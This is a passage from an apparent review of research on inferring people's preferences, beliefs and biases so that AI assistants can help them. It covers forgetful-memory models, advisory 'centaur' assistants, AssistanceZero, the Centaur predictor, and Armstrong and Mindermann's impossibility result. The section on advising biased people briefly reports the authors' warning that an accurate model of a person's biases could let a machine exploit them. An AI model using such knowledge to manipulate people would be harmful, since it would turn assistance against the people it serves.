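The large gain in the maze is the least informative result, because the budget model itself generated the moves. It shows that the method can find budgets that are really there. The other tasks used human data. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and each step of thinking is a round of "how would the listener understand this?". In chess, a step is one more position examined. The gains on human data were tiny, and the budget model did slightly worse in one case. (In chess, the rival varied how strongly players relied on their first instincts, instead of adding ordinary noise.)

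Stronger chess players had larger inferred budgets, as did people facing stronger opponents or playing with more time. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. These patterns suggest that the budget measures something real about how people think. But everyone in these games wanted to win, so the results don't show that a budget model would recover goals the machine hadn't been given.

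### Planning from a fading memory

Someone looking for their phone checks several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such a person and presents a way for a machine to infer both how forgetful they are and what they currently believe. The work belongs to computational rationality, which treats people as doing the best they can within the limits of their minds.

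In the usual model, a rational person who can't see everything uses each new observation to update their belief by Bayes' rule, and then no longer needs the observation. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the person instead keeps memories of past observations, and these memories can change later. At every step, the person rebuilds their belief from their current memories. Forgetting one old observation can therefore undo a conclusion they reached long ago.

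The person then applies the noisily rational rule to the long-run value of each action for someone with that belief and memory. They plan around their own forgetfulness, as people do when they write a shopping list.

The test is a T-shaped maze. A simulated person starts in a corridor, with an object such as a ball in a room at the bottom and two exits at the top. Only the exit marked with the same object earns a reward, which shrinks as time passes. Forgetting has a single parameter, m, which is the probability that the person forgets each remembered sighting of the object at each step. At m = 0.4, one sighting survives three rounds of forgetting with probability 0.6³ = 0.22. If the person had also looked at the object on the two steps before that sighting, the chance that at least one of the three survived would be 0.37.

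Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for each of 11 values of m from 0 to 1. With perfect memory (m = 0), the person looks once and goes straight to the right exit. At m = 0.4 they stay to take more looks, and at m = 0.7 they set off, forget, and go back to check. At m = 1 they pick an exit at random without looking. Each behaviour is the best plan for someone with that memory, though an observer might call all but the first irrational.

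The machine sees what the person sees and does, but not m or the contents of their memory, M. Its belief about both after the person takes action a is

$$P(m, M_t \mid \text{history}) \propto P(a_t \mid M_t, m) \sum_{M_{t-1}} P(M_t \mid M_{t-1}, o_t, m)\; P(m, M_{t-1} \mid \text{earlier history})$$

where o is the latest observation. The number of possible memories soon becomes too large for an exact calculation. A particle filter gets round this by tracking a limited set of weighted guesses, called particles. Here the filter is nested: the outer particles are candidate values of m, and each has its own inner set of simulated memories. At every step, the machine does the following:

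1. It adds the latest observation to each simulated memory, then deletes sightings at that candidate's rate.
2. It works out what a person with that memory would believe.
3. It looks up how likely such a person would be to take the action it has just seen, and multiplies the memory's weight by that probability.
4. It multiplies the weight of each candidate m by the average of these probabilities over its memories.

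Suppose the person saw the ball three steps ago and now turns back towards the room. Suppose also that someone who still remembers the ball would turn back 2 per cent of the time, and someone who has forgotten it 80 per cent of the time. At m = 0 the person certainly remembers the ball, so the probability of turning back is 0.02. At m = 0.7 the person still remembers it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the probability of turning back is 0.973 × 0.8 + 0.027 × 0.02 = 0.78. If the two candidates started with equal weight, m = 0.7 now has over 97 per cent of it. Almost all the weight is also on simulated memories that no longer contain the ball, so the machine has inferred both that the person is forgetful and that they have forgotten the ball. The ordinary noisy rule could only have raised β, which would also predict aimless wandering in the rest of the maze.

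The filter recovered m accurately within 100 steps, spread over several trips through the maze. The final estimate was off by 0.0087 on average across all 11 true values and five random repetitions. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips. The error had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps and by 95 per cent after 78. Some values were harder to separate than others. In one run with a true m of 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because people with either value often behave alike.

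Zhu and colleagues then let the machine help. It was given the right exit and could stay silent, remind the person of something they had seen for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. The simulated person always believed reminders but took suggestions only when unsure. The machine learned to stay mostly silent when m was 0.3 or lower. It gave moderately forgetful people reminders and some suggestions, often just before they had to choose an exit. When m was 0.9 or higher, it relied more on direct suggestions, since the person would forget a reminder almost at once.

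An error of 0.0087 is impressive, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The simulated person forgot according to exactly the model the machine used, and the true m was always one of the machine's 11 candidates. The machine was also given the layout of the maze and the person's goal. If it hadn't been given the goal, walking to the other exit after seeing a ball could have meant that the person had forgotten the ball or that they wanted something else. Zhu and colleagues also say their simple model of forgetting is probably not enough for realistic people.

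### Advising someone while learning their biases

An assistant can learn about a person's biases from how they respond to its suggestions. In Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, the machine proposes an action, and the person either allows it or overrides it at a personal cost c. This resembles deferring in the off-switch game, except that it happens at every step and the machine can use each answer later. The person overrides when

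$$V(b) - Q(b, a) > c$$

where V(b) is the value of what they think is the best action, given their belief b, and Q(b, a) is what they think the machine's proposal is worth. The person makes one simplifying assumption, which is that the machine will agree with them from the next step onwards.

One simulation reuses the tempting doughnut shop. The machine first tries to drive the person to a vegan restaurant by the shortest route, and the person takes over when the doughnuts get close. The machine infers how impatient the person is and how much they dislike taking over. If they dislike it moderately, the machine learns to propose a detour that adds two steps, early enough that the person doesn't think it worth overriding. If they hardly dislike it at all, they override every time and the machine can't help. In a second simulation, the person greatly overestimates the chance that certain moves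 will fail, and the machine infers their beliefs in about 10 steps. When the researchers give the mistaken beliefs to the machine instead, it learns from the person's overrides to behave better.

Knowing that someone has a false belief does not always make it possible to help them. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects good rocks and can test them from a distance with a sensor. The machine has an accurate model of the sensor and treats it as reliable, but the person thinks it is nearly useless. Suppose the sensor is right 95 per cent of the time and the person believes it is right 55 per cent of the time. One good reading raises the machine's confidence that a rock is good from 50 to 95 per cent, but the person would need 15 good readings in a row to be as confident. Driving to every rock, as the person originally wanted to do, could be quicker than taking that many readings.

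In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023), the person takes all or most of the actions. They first pick their own favourite action, then may switch to the machine's suggestion, and the better it looks to them by comparison, the more likely they are to switch. In one simulated task, the person plans a day trip from 100 sights, and half the simulated people refuse to consider anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose one of them turns down a museum 800 metres away. A machine that doesn't account for this habit will infer that they don't care for museums, while one that allows for the possibility will wait for better evidence, such as their response to a museum within 500 metres of the route.

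After 11 exchanges, a machine that inferred whether each person had the habit helped significantly more than machines that assumed nobody or everybody had it. A second task, managing a shop's stock, gave a similar result for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. On average, they earned 124 alone and 186 with advice. A machine that took over with full knowledge of their goals earned 188, and one that watched them first and then took over earned 166. With advice, a person can also turn down a bad suggestion, although some biases could make them accept it.

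These assistants have only helped simulated people, whose biases were always among those the assistant was considering. De Peuter and Kaski point out that they did not test what happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong. They also warn that an accurate model of someone's biases could help a machine exploit them.

### Choosing the wrong mechanism

Every method here requires a designer to decide in advance what kind of mistake people make. The designer can then estimate from the data how forgetful someone is, or how much they fear losses, but only if the model includes that trait. If the model omits the real cause of a mistake, the fitted model will account for the effects through something else, and the person's preferences are often the easiest thing to adjust.

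A mechanism for mistakes can also explain away choices that weren't mistakes. In the closed café example, if the person likes burgers best and knows about the closure, they will turn left every day. The machine that doesn't model beliefs gets this right, and its probability for burgers rises from 20 per cent to 65 per cent after one day and 93 per cent after two. But a machine that treats it as certain that the person hasn't heard about the closure will learn nothing from these choices, because it predicts that noodle lovers and burger lovers turn left equally often. After a month it will still give noodles an 80 per cent probability, and it may keep announcing that the café has closed. To avoid this, the model must also assume that people who find a door locked remember it, though this could be wrong for a very forgetful person.

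It is safer to include several mechanisms and use the data to choose between them, as Evans and colleagues did with false beliefs and temptation. But each added mechanism is another possible explanation for the same choice. Someone who takes the long route past the noodle shop might have a false belief, want to avoid doughnuts, have made a slip, or still be finding out what they like. Kwon and colleagues warn that their extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce. A neural network could learn the form of the bias, so a designer wouldn't have to choose it, but this would also require assumptions.

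More data of the same kind may not help, because some false beliefs and some unusual rewards produce identical behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new situation from its past behaviour alone. A machine that can act could instead change what the person knows and watch what they do. For example, if it tells someone walking left to lunch that the café has closed and they keep going, they probably want a burger.

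## Learning from data how people decide

A designer who can't say which mistakes people make could have a machine learn them from records of behaviour. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict a person's next action from their situation. The designer doesn't have to choose a noise level or list any biases. But behaviour cloning leaves out what the person wants, so researchers who hope to build helpful machines usually combine the data with some assumption about goals.

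### Learning biases and rewards together

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that attributed this to random noise couldn't tell whether the student had wanted to finish earlier or even later.

They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards and a map of the surroundings into actions. An optimal planner finds the best route, while a short-sighted one looks only a few steps ahead. Instead of choosing a planner, they train a neural network f with adjustable parameters θ to act as one. If W is a list of environments, R the rewards in each, and Π the observed behaviour, the machine looks for

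$$\min_{\theta,\, R}\; L\big(f_\theta(W, R),\, \Pi\big)$$

where L measures how badly the predicted actions match the real ones.

This can't work without further assumptions, because many combinations of planner and reward fit any behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then add one of two further assumptions:

- **The machine knows what the person wanted in some tasks.** It learns the planner from those tasks, then keeps it fixed while inferring the rewards in the others.
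- **The person is close to optimal.** The machine first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people in small grid mazes. Some gave in to temptation, planned too few steps ahead or misjudged how often their moves would fail, and six of the 12 chose noisily. The score was the share of the available reward that a machine would collect by planning with the inferred rewards. The network averaged 67 per cent under the assumption of optimal behaviour and 80 per cent under the assumption of noisy rationality. It averaged 90 per cent when it learned the planner from known rewards, and about 86 per cent when it started from the assumption that people are near-optimal.

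However, the network planned imperfectly. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score from about 87 to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than this loss from imperfect planning. Their full results are more favourable to learning, since the same exact planner averaged only 72 per cent across all 12 kinds of people. In these mazes, ignoring noise did far more damage than ignoring bias. The exact planner scored at least 87 per cent with everyone who chose without noise, however biased they were, but below 10 per cent with two of the noisy kinds.

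### Mistakes that repeat

The noisily rational rule treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the model is given that the person just wants to get to work, the rule still predicts route B on the fifth day.

Their alternative applies the rule to whole policies. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward it can be expected to earn. The person draws one policy at the start and keeps it:

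$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, \exp\left(\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}\right)$$

P₀ describes how common each policy would be if rewards didn't matter. Laidlaw and Dragan choose a P₀ that favours consistent habits. Suppose there are only two routes, and always taking A is worth 2β less in total than always taking B. With the P₀ from their experiments, the model initially gives A a 20 per cent chance of being taken. This rises to 71 per cent after one day on route A and 93 per cent after four. A noisily rational model that started at 20 per cent would still give A a 20 per cent chance after those four days.

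Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes a smaller change to the usual rule by letting the noise level vary with the situation.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it had not been trained on human play and had to adapt within a single game of under three minutes. Robot partners trained with the new model also did better than those trained with the noisily rational model, at least when they played with a simulated person. But robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that couldn't, so these tests don't show that adapting to a person's habits made the robots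 more helpful.

The model also required a known reward, which was easy to specify in a game about making soup. In the walk-to-work example, if the person's goal were unknown, a liking for the scenery could explain just as well why they took route A on four days.

### Helping to build an unknown house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used learned human models in an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. The two build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person sees a transparent blueprint of it. There are ten block types, including air, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

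The assistant can't update the probability of each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so it uses a neural network. The network takes in everything both players have done so far and estimates the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house. If it gives stone a probability of p at an empty location, placing stone there earns an average immediate reward of 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. The network also predicts the person's next action, suggests good moves for the assistant, and estimates how much reward is still to come.

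To choose a move, the assistant plays out many possible futures:

1. It tries one of its own actions.
2. It draws the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting state and averages the reward over the possible houses.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a state it hasn't considered before, and uses the network's estimate of the reward from there on.

The network learns by playing with a simulated person on houses already known to the trainers, who can therefore correct its guesses. In a test without memory, the assistant contributed nothing to the house.

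Separating the prediction of the goal from the choice of action also helped. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn both at once from the reward, built at most 7 per cent of the house even after careful tuning. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and reduced the number of times the person placed or broke a block from 200 to 158.

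### Which human model worked best

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two came from reward alone, one of them an approximation of noisy rationality. Three used behaviour cloning, trained on 18 building sessions by five people. The last three combined the approaches by searching for rewarding actions while favouring those that the cloned model considered likely. The table shows the best predictor from each approach, plus the noisily rational model:

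| Human model | Prediction error, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward alone, with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning and search combined | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 per cent, and an error of 6.85 to about 0.1 per cent. The reward-based models predicted poorly because they built much faster than people do.

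Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best but built too slowly. When it runs by itself, each small error leads to a situation slightly less like those in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Adding search kept almost all of the accuracy and brought the building speed close to real people's. Laidlaw and colleagues still had to set how strongly the model favoured reward over imitation, and they chose a value that matched human speed.

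They also trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the other human models. The combined models produced the best assistants, and the two reward-based models produced the worst.

### Results with real users

The final assistant, AssistanceZero, was trained with the combined model and compared with two main alternatives. One resembled programming tools that complete a user's code. It learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With a simulated person, the first built 2 per cent of the house, the second built 3 per cent, and AssistanceZero built 26 per cent.

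After a practice round, sixteen people each built a house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying orders. They rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. People using AssistanceZero also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built walls one block too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

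This is better evidence than most in the assistance games literature, because real people took part and the assistant had not seen their houses before. But the imitating assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, so more data might narrow the gap. The human models learned how people build a known house. Everyone in the study wanted exactly what the blueprint showed, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could tell a builder's mistakes from unusual taste.

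### Language models as predictors of choice

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a description of the task and their choices so far.

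Centaur predicted new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Its average error, on the same kind of scale as in the building game, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a participant made, and the specialised models about 57 per cent. Centaur also did well in experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a gambling task.

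Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish, as the slow cloned builder showed. Binz and colleagues let Centaur continue from its own choices in three tasks and found broadly human patterns. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur failed in another task, where the better option changes partway through. People switch to the new option, but Centaur tended to repeat its earlier choice indefinitely. Centaur doesn't have to make the switch itself when it predicts a real person's choices, because the record it is given already contains that person's switch.

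Newer models use a wider range of data. Ye, Huo and colleagues released Chiron in November 2026, in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. It learned from surveys of personality and values as well as from choices. In simulated social science experiments, it estimated the size of experimental effects with 82 to 94 per cent less error than the models it was compared with. But high accuracy does not always require giving up theory. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes psychological theories as short computer programs. These programs matched or beat Centaur, and researchers can read them.

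### Whether language models expect people to be too rational

A developer might skip the extra training and ask a general language model what a person will do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble worth most on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. Asking the model to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's brought its answers closer to what people had chosen.

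Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 cases in which someone picks one set of objects over others, and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. Both sets of answers seemed to rest on the assumption that the person had chosen rationally. Agreement with human judges is therefore weak evidence that a machine has inferred someone's preferences correctly, because the judges may make the same mistake.

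A number-guessing game gave a similar result. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone reasoned perfectly, everyone would choose 0, but against people who average 50, the best choice is about 33. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) found that most language models chose lower numbers than people do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they played as if their opponents were more logical than they were.

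These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern may depend on the kind of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how language models themselves answer questions from experiments on human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers about preferences but often gave rational answers about beliefs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning before answering made models' own choices more consistent with expected utility. So a model that gets better at solving a problem may not get better at predicting people's mistakes on it unless it also learns from records of such mistakes, as Centaur did.

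### What a good prediction leaves out

The strongest reason to learn human models from data is that the usual alternative, noisy rationality, sometimes fails completely. It couldn't explain people's behaviour in Overcooked or the building game even when their reward was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that nobody should expect a model that fails in this way to recover an unknown reward from the same behaviour. Learned models also capture mistakes that no one has named, which is useful for any task where the machine only has to predict what a person will do.

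Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a machine has correctly inferred what a person wants. Shah and colleagues ran a version of their method that adjusted the planner and rewards together without starting from a near-optimal planner. For an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly in mazes with the walls rearranged, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. But a machine using the rewards inferred by the first version would have collected only 3 per cent of the available reward, compared with about 88 per cent for the other version.

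Psychologists have raised a related objection to Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's choices shows that a model works the way people do. The objection doesn't matter if a machine only has to predict choices, but helping people also requires working out which choices to support and which to correct. A perfect predictor would show that a noodle lover who hasn't heard about the café's closure will turn left, but that prediction alone gives no reason to mention the closure.

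A learned model may also become less accurate once the machine starts to act, because its data describe people in other circumstances. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that imitation learned in one environment may not transfer to another. The effect was small in the building game, where the model trained to imitate people who built alone had an error of 2.11 for people building alone and 2.15 for people working with a human assistant. Centaur also performed well on new tasks. But neither result covers a machine that changes what people know or how much they trust it. Records of ordinary lunches don't show what someone does when a machine tells them the café has closed, whereas a model of their goals and beliefs makes a prediction straight away.

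One way to combine the approaches is to use data to find where a person's teaching was unreliable, then ask about those points. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot detects this from the demonstrations and discards its estimate for distance from people, but keeps what it learned about the other features. It then asks the person to compare two routes that differ in that distance, and tells them to focus on the difference. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the robot's estimate of what people wanted. The method still treats the answers as noisily rational.

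## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes?

Shah and colleagues found that a neural network could predict most of an optimal demonstrator's actions while inferring almost useless rewards. More data would not have fixed this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a machine that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not rule out anything they might want without assuming something about how they choose.

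### One behaviour, many explanations

Like Shah and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and limitations. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour π if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π.

For example, someone sets an alarm every Sunday night so that they can go running on Monday, and switches it off every Monday morning. Most people would say that they want to be fit but give in to temptation. Other pairs explain the behaviour equally well:

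| What the person wants | How they choose | How a machine should help |
|---|---|---|
| To be fit | Give in to temptation | Get them out of bed |
| To set the alarm on Sunday and switch it off on Monday | Always take the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave them alone |
| To do anything else on those two occasions | Always take the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop them both times |
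| Nothing | Do the same thing whatever the rewards are | It makes no difference |
| To be unfit | Give in to temptation, but treat every reward as its opposite | Keep them from exercising |

The planner that ignores rewards fits with any reward function, which proves the theorem. The reversal in the last row also works for any pair (p, R). If −p is the planner that acts as p would if every reward had the opposite sign, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair produces the same choices as the original. Wängberg and colleagues' anti-rational type is −p when p always picks the better of two options.

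Acting cautiously doesn't protect a machine that can't tell whether a person wants R or −R. Suppose the best and worst plans under R differ in value by M. The machine's plan falls between them. If it is closer to the worst plan, the machine loses at least M/2 when the person wants R, and if it is closer to the best, the machine loses at least M/2 when the person wants −R. More generally, for every plan there is some reward function under which the machine loses at least half of the most it could lose, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues.

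### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

Given a program that describes any pair, a few extra lines of code can run the planner on the reward function and so produce the person's behaviour. A few more lines can turn that behaviour into one of the odd pairs in the table, such as the planner that ignores rewards. If c is the length of all the extra code, then

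$$K(\text{odd pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, including the true one. Reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so K(−p, −R) is also within c of K(p, R).

A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the sensible explanation of the alarm needs 100 more bits than the explanation in which the planner ignores rewards, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. Observing the person can't change this ratio, because both explanations predict the behaviour perfectly.

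Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation needs many more bits, and they support this with informal arguments. The sensible explanation has to specify how strong every bias is. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation may also need information that the behaviour doesn't contain, since people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument.

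The conjecture could be wrong. Perhaps the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is to describe their actual planner and reward function, in which case the true pair would be about as simple as the odd ones. Even then, we couldn't identify the true pair by its simplicity, and the result about −R doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to help. Penalising slow programs doesn't penalise the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three simplest odd pairs, but someone could get around this by combining them, for example by using one on weekdays and another at weekends. The theorem does need a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character description, but only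 if they already knew the true pair.

### Assumptions and evidence from outside the behaviour

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions that people did not learn from observation alone.

A weak assumption is sometimes enough to tell a preference from a mistake. If a person chooses tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, a machine can conclude that they prefer tea by assuming only that they are right more often than not. That assumption doesn't settle the case of the alarm, because the person plans to run every Sunday and stays in bed every Monday. A machine also needs an assumption about which of these choices reflects the person's preference. In Evans and colleagues' model of temptation, the plan does. Most people would probably accept that for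 running, but they might not for someone who plans every Sunday to work through the night.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the unlikely pair. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Reading the code this way works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

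Another approach is to limit the planners and rewards that the machine considers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and traffic on a route. If the person is noisily rational with a known β, the squared error in the inferred weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This measure discounts errors that barely affect behaviour, so it can be small even if some weights are badly wrong. The guarantee also holds for people who aren't noisily rational, but the estimate then approaches the weights that best fit their behaviour, which may not reflect what they care about.

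### What stays hidden when the human model is right

Even if the machine knows β and knows that a person is noisily rational with correct beliefs, it can still confuse wanting to be somewhere with wanting to go there.

With r, T and δ again standing for the immediate reward, the probability of the next state and the weight on the next step, choose any number h(s) for each state and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

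This change is called potential-based reward shaping, and it never affects behaviour. Each time the person enters a state, they gain an amount from h that they lose at the next step. Over a whole plan, the h terms cancel except for −h of the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

Suppose a person decides every hour whether to be at home or in the park next. They get a reward of 2 for each hour they begin in the park and 0 for each hour they begin at home, and δ = ½. Setting h to 0 at home and 4 in the park gives a different reward function:

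| | Likes being in the park | Likes going there, dislikes leaving |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, go to the park | 0 | 2 |
| In the park, stay | 2 | 0 |
| In the park, go home | 2 | −2 |

With β = 1, both reward functions predict that the person will go from home to the park 73 per cent of the time and, once there, will stay 73 per cent of the time. A machine that plans for this person can use either function as long as nothing changes. But suppose a landslide blocks the road, and anyone who sets out ends up back at home. Someone who likes being in the park then has no reason to set out and does so half the time, while someone who likes going there sets out 88 per cent of the time. A machine that inferred the wrong reward function might keep sending the person towards the blocked road.

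### How economists fill the gap

Rawat and Rust explain the problem by comparing what behaviour reveals with what the observer wants to know. The choice probabilities π reveal only differences in long-run value between actions in the same state:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

In the park example, this gives one difference for each of the two states, but there are four rewards to recover. In general, the observer lacks one number per state, which matches the number of values of h.

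Without more information, an observer can always fit the behaviour perfectly with the reward function β log π(a | s). In the park example, this reward is −0.31 for going to the park or staying there and −1.31 for the other two actions. It rewards people for doing what they usually do. The explanation that the person with the alarm wants both to set it and to switch it off works the same way.

An observer can supply the missing numbers by using an anchor action, which is an action in each state whose reward is already known. If the observer knows that staying at home is worth 0 and staying in the park is worth 2, only the true reward function fits. But an observer who assumes that staying put is worth 0 everywhere will infer the other reward function, and its predictions will fit just as well until the road closes. Choosing a believable anchor requires some knowledge of the situation. Rawat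 and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time, in which Lee and colleagues assume that giving up on the series is worth 0.

Watching the person in a second environment can also help. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this reveals the rewards, up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. In the park example, the landslide is enough to tell the two reward functions apart, because they predict different behaviour after it.

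Some predictions don't require the exact rewards. If the park introduces a fee that lowers the reward for each hour there by 1, both reward functions predict that the person will go, or stay, 62 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that economists can answer certain questions about new policies without knowing which possible reward function is true.

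All this assumes that the observer knows the person's beliefs. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the observer can then estimate from data. The noodle lover who walks to a closed café violates this assumption. If beliefs are unknown too, the park example has four more unknowns, one probability for each action in each state, and the observer still gets only two numbers from behaviour.

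An observer who knows the rewards can instead infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers could reasonably assume that winning the game was worth 1 to the server and losing it 0, so the value of aiming in a given direction was the server's believed chance of winning the game after doing so. If β were 0.1, a server who aimed wide 73 per cent of the time and down the middle otherwise would believe that aiming wide raised their chance of winning the game by 10 percentage points. The study also had to restrict the form of these beliefs, because choices again reveal only differences in value. Reddy and colleagues similarly used known goals to learn how people expected a device to respond.

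### People who are still finding out what they like

A viewer may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes, but a machine may not know when the viewer stopped exploring. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what a machine can infer if it sees the viewer's choices but not how much they enjoyed each film.

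One possible assumption is that the viewer eventually does about as well as if they had always chosen their favourite genre. Their regret after T choices is the total reward they would have had from always choosing that genre, minus the total they had. The assumption is that their average regret (regret divided by T) shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Under this assumption, the machine can learn the best option by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the viewer's regret is at most f(T), the machine's guesses lose at most 1 + f(T) in total. When the viewer faces choices in several states, the machine uses the last choice in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

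The assumption of vanishing regret rules out reversed rewards, because a viewer who preferred comedies but always watched thrillers would accumulate regret with every film. It also rules out people who never learn. If someone wants to be fit but switches off the alarm every Monday for life, a machine that relies on this assumption will infer that they want to stay in bed.

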